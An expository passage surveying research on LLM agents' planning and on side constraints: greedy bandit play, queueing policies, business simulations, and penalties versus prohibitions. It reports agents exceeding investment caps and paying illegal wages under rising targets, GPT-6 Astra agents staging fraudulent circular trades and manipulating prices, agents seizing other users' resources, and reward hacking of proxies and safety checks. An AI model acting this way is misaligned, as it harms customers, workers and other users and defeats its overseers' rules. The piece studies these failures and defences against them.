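score = average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is how many of them went to this button. After 20 presses, a button that averaged 0.6 over 16 presses scores 1.21, and one that averaged 0.4 over 4 presses scores 1.62. The rule therefore tries the second one again.

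Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (*LLMs are Greedy Agents*, 2025) tested three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of Google models from 2024, on such problems. Each game lasted 50 presses. With 10 buttons, the model with 2 billion parameters tried 40% of them on average, and those with 9 and 27 billion tried 65%. When they did not write out their reasoning before each choice, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. The models tried hardly any new buttons after the tenth press. They earned considerably more than random pressing would, but less than the upper confidence bound method.

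The smallest model's main fault was copying. When its history was filled with presses of one button, it chose that button 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time and was more clearly greedy, favoring the button that had given the best rewards so far.

The models' written reasoning was correct in 87% of cases, but they still took the greedy action in 64% of those cases, so poor understanding doesn't fully explain their greediness. Schmied and colleagues then trained the models on their own reasoning with ordinary reinforcement learning. The trained models explored more and acted on correct reasoning more often, though their exploration was still not optimal. Training also improved their play at tic-tac-toe, where a move does change the state. Earlier researchers had found that leading models barely beat a random opponent at this game.

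These results may be weak evidence about current agents. The models were small, and by default they had 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, for reasoning and answer combined. They made better decisions when given more tokens for reasoning, and current agents often have far more.

### What the proof about step-wise scoring assumes

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general argument that would apply to models of any size. It treats step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy that scores each possible action and takes the one with the highest score. The paper proves that such a policy can fall arbitrarily far short of the best one. For any scoring rule that ranks one action above another in some state, and any number M, there is a deterministic task in which the greedy agent earns 0 and the best policy earns at least M.

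The proof fixes the score first, then chooses the task. Suppose an agent scores the left door 0.6 and the right door 0.4. We can then build a task with a reward of M at the second step behind the right door and nothing behind the left. The agent goes left and earns nothing. If the reward were behind the left door instead, the same agent's choice would be optimal.

The theorem does not assume that the score contains any information about later rewards. If the score equals the expected total reward under the best policy, then picking the highest score is optimal, by the Bellman equation. Training on final results pushes a model's preferences in that direction, but they may not get there. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for step-wise scoring, but only an experiment can show whether a particular model's scores reflect later rewards.

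Considering more options at each step doesn't restore the guarantee. Beam search keeps several partial plans and drops those with the lowest total scores so far. If it keeps three plans, three higher-scoring doors are enough to make it drop the right door before reaching the reward. Looking one step further ahead would reveal the reward in this example, and Wang and colleagues prove that one step of lookahead can be enough to find the best policy in tasks where every policy based on the scores earns nothing. But a lookahead of any fixed depth can miss a reward that lies one step beyond it.

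The experiments used questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Every question came with a part of the network that contained a correct path. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. As the paths got longer, accuracy fell quickly with single-step choice and beam search, and more slowly with lookahead.

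The researchers also looked for traps at the first step, which are moves with a high immediate score that lead to a poor part of the network. Single-step choice and beam search often chose these moves, and lookahead did so much less often. The methods did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap, so the difference between the methods came almost entirely from the first move.

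Wang and colleagues built a planner called FLARE, which simulates possible futures, uses the results to rate the next action, takes that action and then plans again. With FLARE, the small Llama model often beat GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model from 2024, which reasoned step by step. Both models were already old when the paper appeared. The network also gave FLARE exact information about where each move would lead, which most agents, such as one negotiating a contract, lack.

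### When the model writes the policy

Baek tested much newer models, but only at levels 1 and 2. The models received a mathematical description of a queueing network, with no hint about how to solve it, and up to an hour of computing time to run their own Python code. The program they returned could not call a language model. The strongest model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

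The table shows how much higher the cost of waiting jobs was under its policies than under the best known method. For the first two networks, that method is the exact optimum. For the reentrant lines, in which jobs return to stations they have already visited, it is a policy that earlier researchers trained separately for each network by reinforcement learning. The averages in the last column are calculated from the results for the individual networks.

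| Network | Policy for one network | One algorithm per kind of network | One algorithm for all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criss-cross (6 cases) | 0.0% | 0.0% | +24.7% |
| N-model (1 case) | 0.0% | +0.003% | +98.2% |
| Reentrant line (6 cases) | −5.5% | −5.0% | +3.3% |

The N-model is the system with a dedicated and a flexible server, where greedy service made the routine line grow without limit. In a criss-cross network, two servers handle three queues. For both systems, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs solved the Bellman equation numerically, with a cap on queue length, so the model didn't have to guess good thresholds.

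The reentrant lines have up to 21 queues, too many for that method. Here the program gives each queue q that has jobs waiting the score

μ(q) × [w(q)X(q) − γ w(r)X(r)] + B(q)

and each station serves its highest-scoring queue. X is the length of a queue, r is the queue its jobs move to next, μ is the service rate, and w and B are weights and bonuses that the program tunes by simulation. The factor γ, which here has nothing to do with time, sets how much a long next queue counts against serving this one.

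Suppose a station serves two queues. The first has 12 jobs and feeds another queue of 10, and the second has 5 jobs that leave the network once served. All weights and rates are 1 and all bonuses are 0. At γ = 1, the first queue scores 2 and the second scores 5, so the station serves the second. At γ = 0.5, the first queue scores 7 and the second still scores 5, so the station serves the first.

The rule is a variant of Dai and Lin's maximum-pressure policies, differing from their weighted version only in the factor γ and in never letting a station idle. When Baek tuned both versions the same way, their average costs differed by at most 0.25%. Tuning had a far larger effect, reducing average cost to between 23.5% and 58% of the basic rule's, depending on the size of the network. The model had chosen a known idea that suited the problem and adjusted it well.

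The last column of the table shows the results when Baek asked for a single algorithm for every network with up to 7 servers and 21 queues. GPT-5.6 Sol returned a general rule that combined fixed priorities with pressure. The rule performed close to the trained policies on reentrant lines but almost doubled the cost on the N-model, which needs a threshold that holds the flexible server back. The narrower programs checked whether a network was small enough to solve exactly, and this program could have done the same. A planner who uses a model to write such algorithms should therefore describe the specific kind of system and test the result against an exact solution where one exists.

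Older models did worse even on the narrower requests. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, wrote an algorithm for the N-model under which the queues were unstable, and its algorithm for reentrant lines amounted to a fixed priority list. GPT-5.4, released four months later, came within 0.3% of the optimum on the N-model. When each model wrote a single algorithm for all the reentrant lines, the average gap was +5.8% for GPT-5.1, +2.6% for GPT-5.4 and −5.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

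Part of the success came from being able to run code. When Baek had GPT-5.6 Sol write its algorithms without running anything first, the gap rose to 9.7% on the N-model and to 2.4% on the reentrant lines. The criss-cross algorithm stayed within 0.13% because its program could still solve the Bellman equation later. Luck mattered less, since ten repeated requests for the N-model all gave results within 0.7% of the optimum.

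These problems were unusually well specified, since the prompt either gave the model every arrival rate, service rate and cost it needed or told it that the program would receive them. Researchers have also studied such queues for decades, and Baek can't tell how much the models drew on that literature. The results show that a language model can write a far-sighted policy, but not whether it would act far-sightedly if it had to make each decision itself.

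### When the model makes every decision

*DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) provides some evidence from factory scheduling. It tests agents that assign work to machines while new jobs arrive, machines break down and due dates change. The agent makes each decision online, so this is level 0.

To compare agents fairly, the researchers control how hard each test is. Their difficulty index combines time pressure, the number of machines and operations, lost machine time and congestion. The congestion term is the load of the busiest group of machines divided by one minus that load, as at the filling station, adjusted upward when arrivals or processing times vary more.

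Most agents failed to consistently beat strong dispatching rules, which are simple priority rules that factories use to pick the next job. Extra tools and rounds of self-correction used many more tokens without reliably improving the schedules. Agents given full details of the problem's structure sometimes did worse than agents given a short summary.

A greedy agent might produce this pattern, but so might an agent that plans ahead and loses track of the details. Cao and colleagues describe the agents as robust approximations of known heuristics, which fits either explanation. The contrast with the queueing results is suggestive, but the two studies used different problems. A direct test would give one model a queue and compare its step-by-step choices with those of a program it writes for the same queue.

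### A company run for 500 days

CEO-Bench, a test by researchers at Princeton University, mixes the two levels. The agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days and can write programs to analyze data or carry out many actions at once, but it keeps revising its decisions. The company starts with a million dollars and no customers, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. The score is the cash left at the end, and the agent is out if the balance drops below zero. Advertising and development cost money immediately, while revenue may take weeks to arrive.

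The figures have changed so much since the first results that the ranking of individual models deserves little weight. The Decoder reported that in the first results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a best run of $47.15 million, and two other models also beat a simple rule-based program that earned $15.76 million. In the revised results, three of 16 models still finish their best run above the starting cash, but none beats the program. Claude Fable 5 ends with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. GPT-5.5 falls from $21.3 million to about $33,000.

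The program that beat all the agents makes no forecasts while it runs. It keeps prices and usage limits fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. However, its designers chose the settings by trying many combinations in the simulator, so the planning was done before the run, as in the method of Powell and Ghadimi. An agent has to learn about the market during its only run, so losing to this program is weak evidence that the agent chose greedily.

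An agent that maximized each week's cash would spend as little as possible. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, reacting to setbacks by cutting costs and waiting, and its best run ended with about $71,000. But half of the models went bankrupt or came close to it in at least two of their three runs, which one would not expect from agents that hoard cash.

Poor information explains some of the failures. The agents couldn't see which advertising channel worked best for each group of customers and had to infer it from sales records. Choosing at random would put 20% of spending into the best channel. Three of the weakest models put in less than that, and they also made much larger errors in forecasting their cash four weeks ahead. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better on both measures.

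Execution also affected the results. In three runs with the same market setup, GPT-5.6 Sol earned millions once and went bankrupt around day 190 twice. Claude Fable 5 did worse when run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where it took fewer actions per simulated day. Neither result seems to reflect a stable preference for early rewards.

Shortening the simulation to 50 days didn't solve the problem, since no model in the revised results finished above its starting cash. This suggests the long horizon is not the only difficulty, though 50 days also leave less time for an investment to pay off. Showing the agents the hidden customer data would be a better test for greed, because poor information could no longer explain why an agent refused an investment it knew would pay off.

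### Profit now or growth later

A business-school exercise comes closer to isolating the choice between present and future. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026), models ran a simulated battery company for eight periods. They divided a research budget between a new technology and an established one that initially brought in about 80% of revenue. The score combined total profit, total revenue and final-period revenue from the new technology.

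Scores improved from GPT-3.5 to the small reasoning models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which did best and beat the average of 249 business students. Larger models from later in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored below the students. These larger models made high profits but invested too little in the new technology. Allen and McDonald attribute part of the decline to a systematic bias toward the core business.

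This is the most direct evidence of short-sightedness in fairly recent models, but it depends on how one values the end of the exercise. The new technology's final revenue stands for profits the company would earn after the eighth period, so it works like a value function for the last state. A model that maximized total profit over the eight periods and ignored later profits would also lose points, even if it planned perfectly within those periods. Its fault would be too short a horizon, which is different from choosing the most profitable action in each period.

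### Separate agents that share a resource

Even an agent that plans well for its own user can leave a group worse off, as drivers do on the road network with the extra link. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured this in simulations where several users compete for one resource. In one arrangement, a single coordinator agent served everyone. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other.

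The table gives results for two Anthropic models from 2026. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible value. The third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient moved to make room got a new appointment.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
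| Time before a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Selfish customers in Naor's queue overuse the server, but the agents that shared a computing budget often underused their budget. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once, but in teams of 16 only 10% and 25% did. Teams also used tokens on jobs that they never finished. No agent seemed to take responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 did better than the coordinator.

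GPT and Qwen agents took resources from other users by stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, so the group's total can be high even when individual users are harmed.

Identical agents can also fail to coordinate because they reason alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave groups of nine agents the same record of past results. Groups of one model, Sol, completed an average of 6.00 out of eight possible jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number in its prompt, and fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Across all groups, agents chose the most popular option about 73% of the time in both cases, so the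 different numbers mainly spread the choices more evenly within each group. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever numbers it received.

At the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed but avoided displacing a routine appointment. When Opus 5 agents missed a patient's deadline, they had usually booked a later day. Paliskara and colleagues then constrained the agents' policy by telling them not to replace a same-day visit with any alternative. They also told the agents to act on what they heard from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call. With these three instructions, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator.

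In the last setting, personal assistants edited a shared food order or travel booking, and one user had a special request. The request was almost always sent, but in a third to a half of the runs, the agent that completed the order had not yet received it. A short wait can fix this failure of patience. Among runs in which Opus 5 teams had failed, trying again fulfilled the request 45.5% of the time, compared with 73.1% when the platform blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

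## Side constraints on AI agents

The clinic agents did better once the researchers told them not to replace a same-day visit with any alternative. That instruction is a side constraint, a limit that the designer states separately from the objective and that the agent must respect while pursuing it. Some side constraints help an agent reach its objective, while others, such as a minimum wage, protect people even if they make the objective harder to reach.

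### Average limits, step limits and prohibitions

Researchers in reinforcement learning describe such tasks as constrained decision problems. Each action has a reward and also a cost, which measures the harm the designer wants to limit. In the standard form, which *SHAPO* (2026) sets out, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ β

Here J_r is the expected total reward, J_c the expected total cost and β the limit. For a system that runs indefinitely, the designer can limit the average cost per step instead.

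Suppose an agent controls the heating in an office. The reward is the money it saves, and the cost is how many degrees the office is below the required temperature. For simplicity, the temperature responds immediately.

| Setting | Saving per hour | Degrees too cold |
|---|---|---|
| Full heat | $0 | 0 |
| Reduced heat | $2 | 1 |
| Off | $12 | 4 |

If the office is allowed to be 1 degree too cold on average, the agent does best by turning the heating off for one hour in four, which saves $3 an hour. If the same limit applies to every hour, its best option is reduced heat, which saves $2 an hour. If the office must never be too cold, the agent has to use full heat and saves nothing.

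The average limit saves the most money but leaves the office 4 degrees too cold for six hours a day. It suits harms that depend on the total, such as carbon emissions, but not harms that a single bad hour can cause, such as a burst pipe. Because J_c is an expected value, the limit would also permit a one-in-four chance of leaving the heating off all day.

### Raising a penalty until the limit holds

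A common training method replaces the limit with a penalty λ for each unit of cost. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π of [ J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − β) ]

The policy is trained to make the bracket large, while λ moves in the direction that makes it small. When the policy exceeds the limit, that direction is up. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a study of heating and cooling control, updates the penalty after each round of training by

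λ ← λ + η(c̄ − β)

where c̄ is the average cost in that round and η sets the size of the adjustment. The study also keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum.

In the office example, suppose λ starts at 1 and η is 0.1. Turning the heating off scores 12 − 4 = 8, more than either alternative, so the agent leaves it off. The office is then 3 degrees colder than the limit allows, and λ rises by 0.3 each round. Once λ passes 3, full heat scores best. The office is then 1 degree warmer than the limit requires, so λ falls by 0.1 each round until the agent turns the heating off again. In the long run, λ stays close to 3, the heating is off in a quarter of the rounds, and the average temperature meets the limit. This value of λ is the limit's shadow price, since allowing one more degree of cold on average would save another $3 an hour.

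A single policy can behave differently from the average over all rounds. If training stops after any one round, the developer may end up with an agent that never heats the office or one that always does. A policy that chooses randomly between the two settings would avoid this.

No value of λ makes the agent choose reduced heat, because at λ = 3 that setting scores −1 and the others score 0. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) notes that penalties that add reward and cost with fixed weights can't single out a policy if a mixture of other policies does better on average. A designer who wants the office to be at most 1 degree too cold in every hour has to limit each action directly. The heating study does this by projection, which replaces a proposed action with the nearest one that a model predicts will meet the requirement. If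 the model's prediction is wrong, the office may still exceed the limit.

### How a reward can outbid a penalty

A penalty leaves the harmful action available at a price. In an example from *SARC* (2026), a safe action earns 0. A risky one usually earns G, but with probability ε it causes a violation and a penalty M instead. An agent that maximizes expected reward takes the risk whenever

(1 − ε)G > εM

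If an opportunity's value G is 10 and one attempt in 10,000 causes a violation, the penalty has to be at least 99,990 to deter the agent. If the designer sets it at 100,000, an opportunity worth 11 makes the risk worthwhile again. A prohibition on the risky action would hold at any value of G, because the agent would no longer weigh the action by its reward.

Penalties can work, and *SARC* doesn't claim otherwise. A designer who knows the largest possible gain and the smallest relevant probability can set a penalty that always exceeds the gain. But *CSPO* (2026) warns that very large penalties make training noisier and can make the agent too cautious.

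The shape of the penalty also matters. If the office agent pays nothing up to the average limit and then ρ times the square of the excess, it will exceed the limit by 1.5/ρ degrees. That excess is 0.15 degrees at ρ = 10, and it shrinks as ρ grows but never reaches zero. With a penalty proportional to the excess, the agent stops exactly at the limit once the rate is above $3 per degree.

Prohibitions are harder to write than they look. Almost every action carries some small risk, so a ban on all risk would rule out almost everything an agent could do. The designer has to decide which actions are risky enough to forbid.

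### Staying close to a trusted policy

In the office, the reward correctly measured what the designer wanted, and every limit reduced it. When the reward is only a proxy for what the designer wants, a limit can improve the true result, as when a ban on holding the unit stopped the clerk from chasing commissions. That ban required someone to know which action was harmful. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes keeping the agent close to a policy that people already trust, which doesn't require that knowledge.

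The trusted policy is called the base policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. Training on speed alone produced self-driving cars that blocked highway on-ramps. Highway traffic moved faster, but the cars on the ramps stood still.

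If r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²) ]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions departs from the base policy's, and it grows quickly when the agent seeks out rare situations. If normal drivers block a ramp 1% of the time and the new policy blocks it half the time, χ² is about 24. At r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so it no longer rules out a loss.

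The researchers therefore trained agents on the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. The table shows the true reward, where higher (less negative) is better. One version of the penalty compared only the actions the policies would take in a given state. The other also compared which states they reached.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Similar actions | Similar states and actions | Trained on true reward |
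|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same | not tested |

The insulin task shows why keeping actions similar may not be enough. The proxy gave too much weight to the price of insulin, so the agent learned to give slightly less at each step. Each dose was close to a normal one, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost any penalty based only on differences in actions fails to guarantee a gain in true reward. In ordinary chatbot training, each answer counts as a single step, so penalizing differences in actions is equivalent to penalizing differences in the states and actions that occur over a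 whole run. They expect the two penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. For each version, the table shows the result for the best of several penalty strengths, and picking the best required the true reward, which a developer with only a proxy wouldn't have. The developer could use the theorem to choose a strength, but would have to estimate the correlation it depends on.

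A developer who found a perfect reward could drop the requirement to stay close to the base policy. A minimum wage, by contrast, exists to protect workers, so an employer's agent should obey it even if the agent's reward captures exactly what the employer wants and obeying lowers that reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack a faulty reward.

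### Limits that stand in the way of a target

Developers often state a limit only in the prompt, where nothing forces the agent to obey it. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight language models on EconSafeBench, 828 cases in which agents use software tools to manage investments, advise clients, or set wages and prices. GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, broke a rule in 8.5% of the actions it took, and GPT-5.4 in 10.7%. Five others did so in 24% to 29%, and the worst, a small Qwen model from 2024, in 40.6%.

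In some of the benchmark's cases, an agent managed a portfolio with a cap on how much it could put into one investment. When the user asked for a trade that would exceed the cap, all eight models refused. When the user only set a target return, two models exceeded the cap in more than 90% of cases and two others in more than 30%. Across the whole benchmark, six of the eight models showed the opposite pattern and broke more rules when someone asked them to. The portfolio cases still show that a model can pass a test of direct requests and break the same limit on its own.

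Other runs lasted 30 periods, with the target raised after every ten. Control agents kept the original target throughout. No portfolio agent exceeded its cap in the first ten periods. In the next ten, when permitted trades could no longer reach the target, the average violation rate was 87.5%. The control agents never broke the rule, so the higher target rather than the length of the run caused the violations.

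Results differed between rules. In a similar test, agents had to cut wage costs, and the last target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five models then paid illegal wages in 47% to 100% of their decisions, and three never did. GPT-5.4 was one of the three, although it had exceeded the portfolio cap in every decision after the tenth period. In a test with a price ceiling on an online platform, raising the target made practically no difference.

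In a constrained decision problem, an agent that can't reach its target without breaking a constraint should miss the target. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) studied the same conflict with older models, in travel planning, web browsing, tool use and medicine. In one task, the agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without air travel, and no train arrived in time. Under high pressure, the share of rule checks that GPT-4o passed fell from 71.1% to 54.5%, while its success rate, which counted tasks completed by breaking rules, rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate on the rule checks fell from 69.2% to 46.8%, but it also completed fewer tasks, so breaking more rules didn't always raise the success rate.

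Reminders did little for GPT-4o under high pressure. It passed 51.1% of the checks when the prompt repeated the rules prominently, and 52.9% when it first reviewed its own plan for violations. Shielding the planning part of the system from urgent messages and failed tools raised Gemini's rate from 46.8% to 55.8%, but raised GPT-4o's by less than two points. Jiang and Tang argue that stronger reasoning makes the problem worse because it helps models justify violations. However, they tested only five models, GPT-4o judged the justifications, and the weakest models passed the fewest checks under high pressure.

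### Rules that fade in long conversations

An agent may also lose track of a rule that doesn't conflict with its goal. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models in 4,416 trials of a scripted software-debugging session. Near the start, the model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report.

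Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it always included the required incident number. Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less often as a conversation goes on but keep meeting requirements, and warns that most security rules are prohibitions.

The detailed results support a narrower conclusion, because compliance varied by model and by rule. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but it obeyed the other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time at every depth. Qwen 3.5 mostly ignored the ban on bullet points in long sessions but kept the other prohibitions. It also left out a required closing tag in more than half of its reports. Gemma 4 broke a rule in only two of 363 trials. Rule-by-rule data exist for only four of the models, none of the rules concerned security,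 and asking for a detailed report encourages bullet points. Gamage recommends repeating the rules every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral, which is an easy precaution even if security rules turn out to be more durable.

### A profit target without a rule

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested what newer models do when a target is hard to reach and no one has forbidden the obvious way to cheat. Its simulation has six firms that trade with each other, each run by an agent, whereas in CEO-Bench an agent runs a single company. When told only to maximize profit, no evaluated agent ever traded with its direct rival.

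The researchers then gave two rival coffee roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target. They told each agent that it would be replaced if it missed the target, and they left the method up to the agent. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster and proposed circular trades, in which the two firms sell each other similar goods at inflated prices. In one run, each roaster sold the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and recorded $30,000 in revenue.

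A profit target of $8,000 led to similar trades. Each firm paid the other $12,000 for a kilogram of coffee beans that had cost about $7. Each firm then recorded its sale as profit and kept the kilogram it had bought on its books as an asset worth $12,000. The table shows how many of three runs included an inflated trade.

| Model running the rival | Revenue target | Profit target | Profit target, stock revalued at the end |
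|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused, telling its rival that the revenue would have "no real economic substance". Each pairing had only three runs, so the differences between the other models mean little.

Revaluing stock at market prices improved the proxy and made inflated trades rare. But two GPT-6 Astra agents then found a way to influence the market price. They stopped selling specialty coffee to shops before the end of the run and traded it with each other at the highest price the revaluation would accept. A side constraint of one sentence in the prompt, either forbidding fraud or warning of an audit, worked better. The inflated trades disappeared, and the agents tried to reach the target by legitimate means such as selling below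 cost.

### Permitted payments that break a shared cap

A group of agents can break a shared limit even when every agent stays within its own. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a customer service department with five roles. Each could approve payments of up to $20 to a customer, while company policy capped the total at $40 per customer per quarter. The customer made contact five times. The total exceeded $40 in 48 of 60 runs with ten models. In 47 of those 48 runs, at least two agents had paid, and every payment was within the $20 limit.

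A payment of $10 to $15 was enough to raise the customer's satisfaction score, and two of the roles were judged on that score, so the agents had a reason to pay. The agent whose payment broke the cap could already see the earlier total in 69% of the 48 runs, but it had searched the policy in only 12.5%. Only one agent mentioned the cap, and most probably never knew about it. Stronger pressure to perform raised the number of runs over the cap from 22 of 30 to 26 of 30, so pressure explains only a small part of the problem.

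Five payments of $20 come to $100, which exceeds the $40 cap. If the company relied on individual limits alone, it would have to lower each one to $8 to guarantee the cap, and $8 is too little to satisfy a customer. A better rule keeps a running total and allows each payment up to $20 or whatever is left of the $40, whichever is smaller. With the remaining budget included in the state, the system can check the limit on the total at every step. After other AI agents diagnosed the failure and changed the workflow's controls, none of 20 new runs with one model exceeded the cap.

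### Checks outside the model

A running total keeps an agent under the cap only if the agent can't ignore it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks every tool call before it runs. Developers write rules in a formal language, for example that an agent must confirm a customer's identity before opening an order, and that the order must belong to that customer. A solver then tests whether the proposed call, added to the record of earlier ones, would break a rule. If so, Agent-C blocks the call and has the model generate another.

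On retail and airline tasks, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of following the rules from 77.4% to 100%, and GPT-5's from 83.7% to 100%. The share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Because tasks completed with a violation weren't counted, the agents didn't necessarily finish more work, but the increase shows that strict enforcement needn't make them less useful.

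Open-weight models followed the rules 38% of the time on average without any check, 74% when another language model judged their actions, and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C scores 100% by design because it blocks every forbidden call. The guarantee covers only rules that developers have correctly written in terms of tool calls and stored data.

A spending cap or a wage floor is easy to express that way, but a ban on misleading customers is not. Ling and colleagues had to rely on a language model to judge some kinds of deception. The model agreed with human reviewers on 89% of a sample, but on only 77% of the cases about playing down bad news.

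Such errors matter more when a system searches for outputs that pass the check. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines systems that generate many outputs and keep the highest-scoring one that a learned safety check accepts. Suppose one output in 1,000 is unsafe, passes the check and scores higher than any safe output. A system that generates a single output has a 0.1% chance of using such an output, but the chance rises to 63% if it generates 1,000 and keeps the best. An exact check on a running total, by contrast, stays reliable however many payments an agent proposes.
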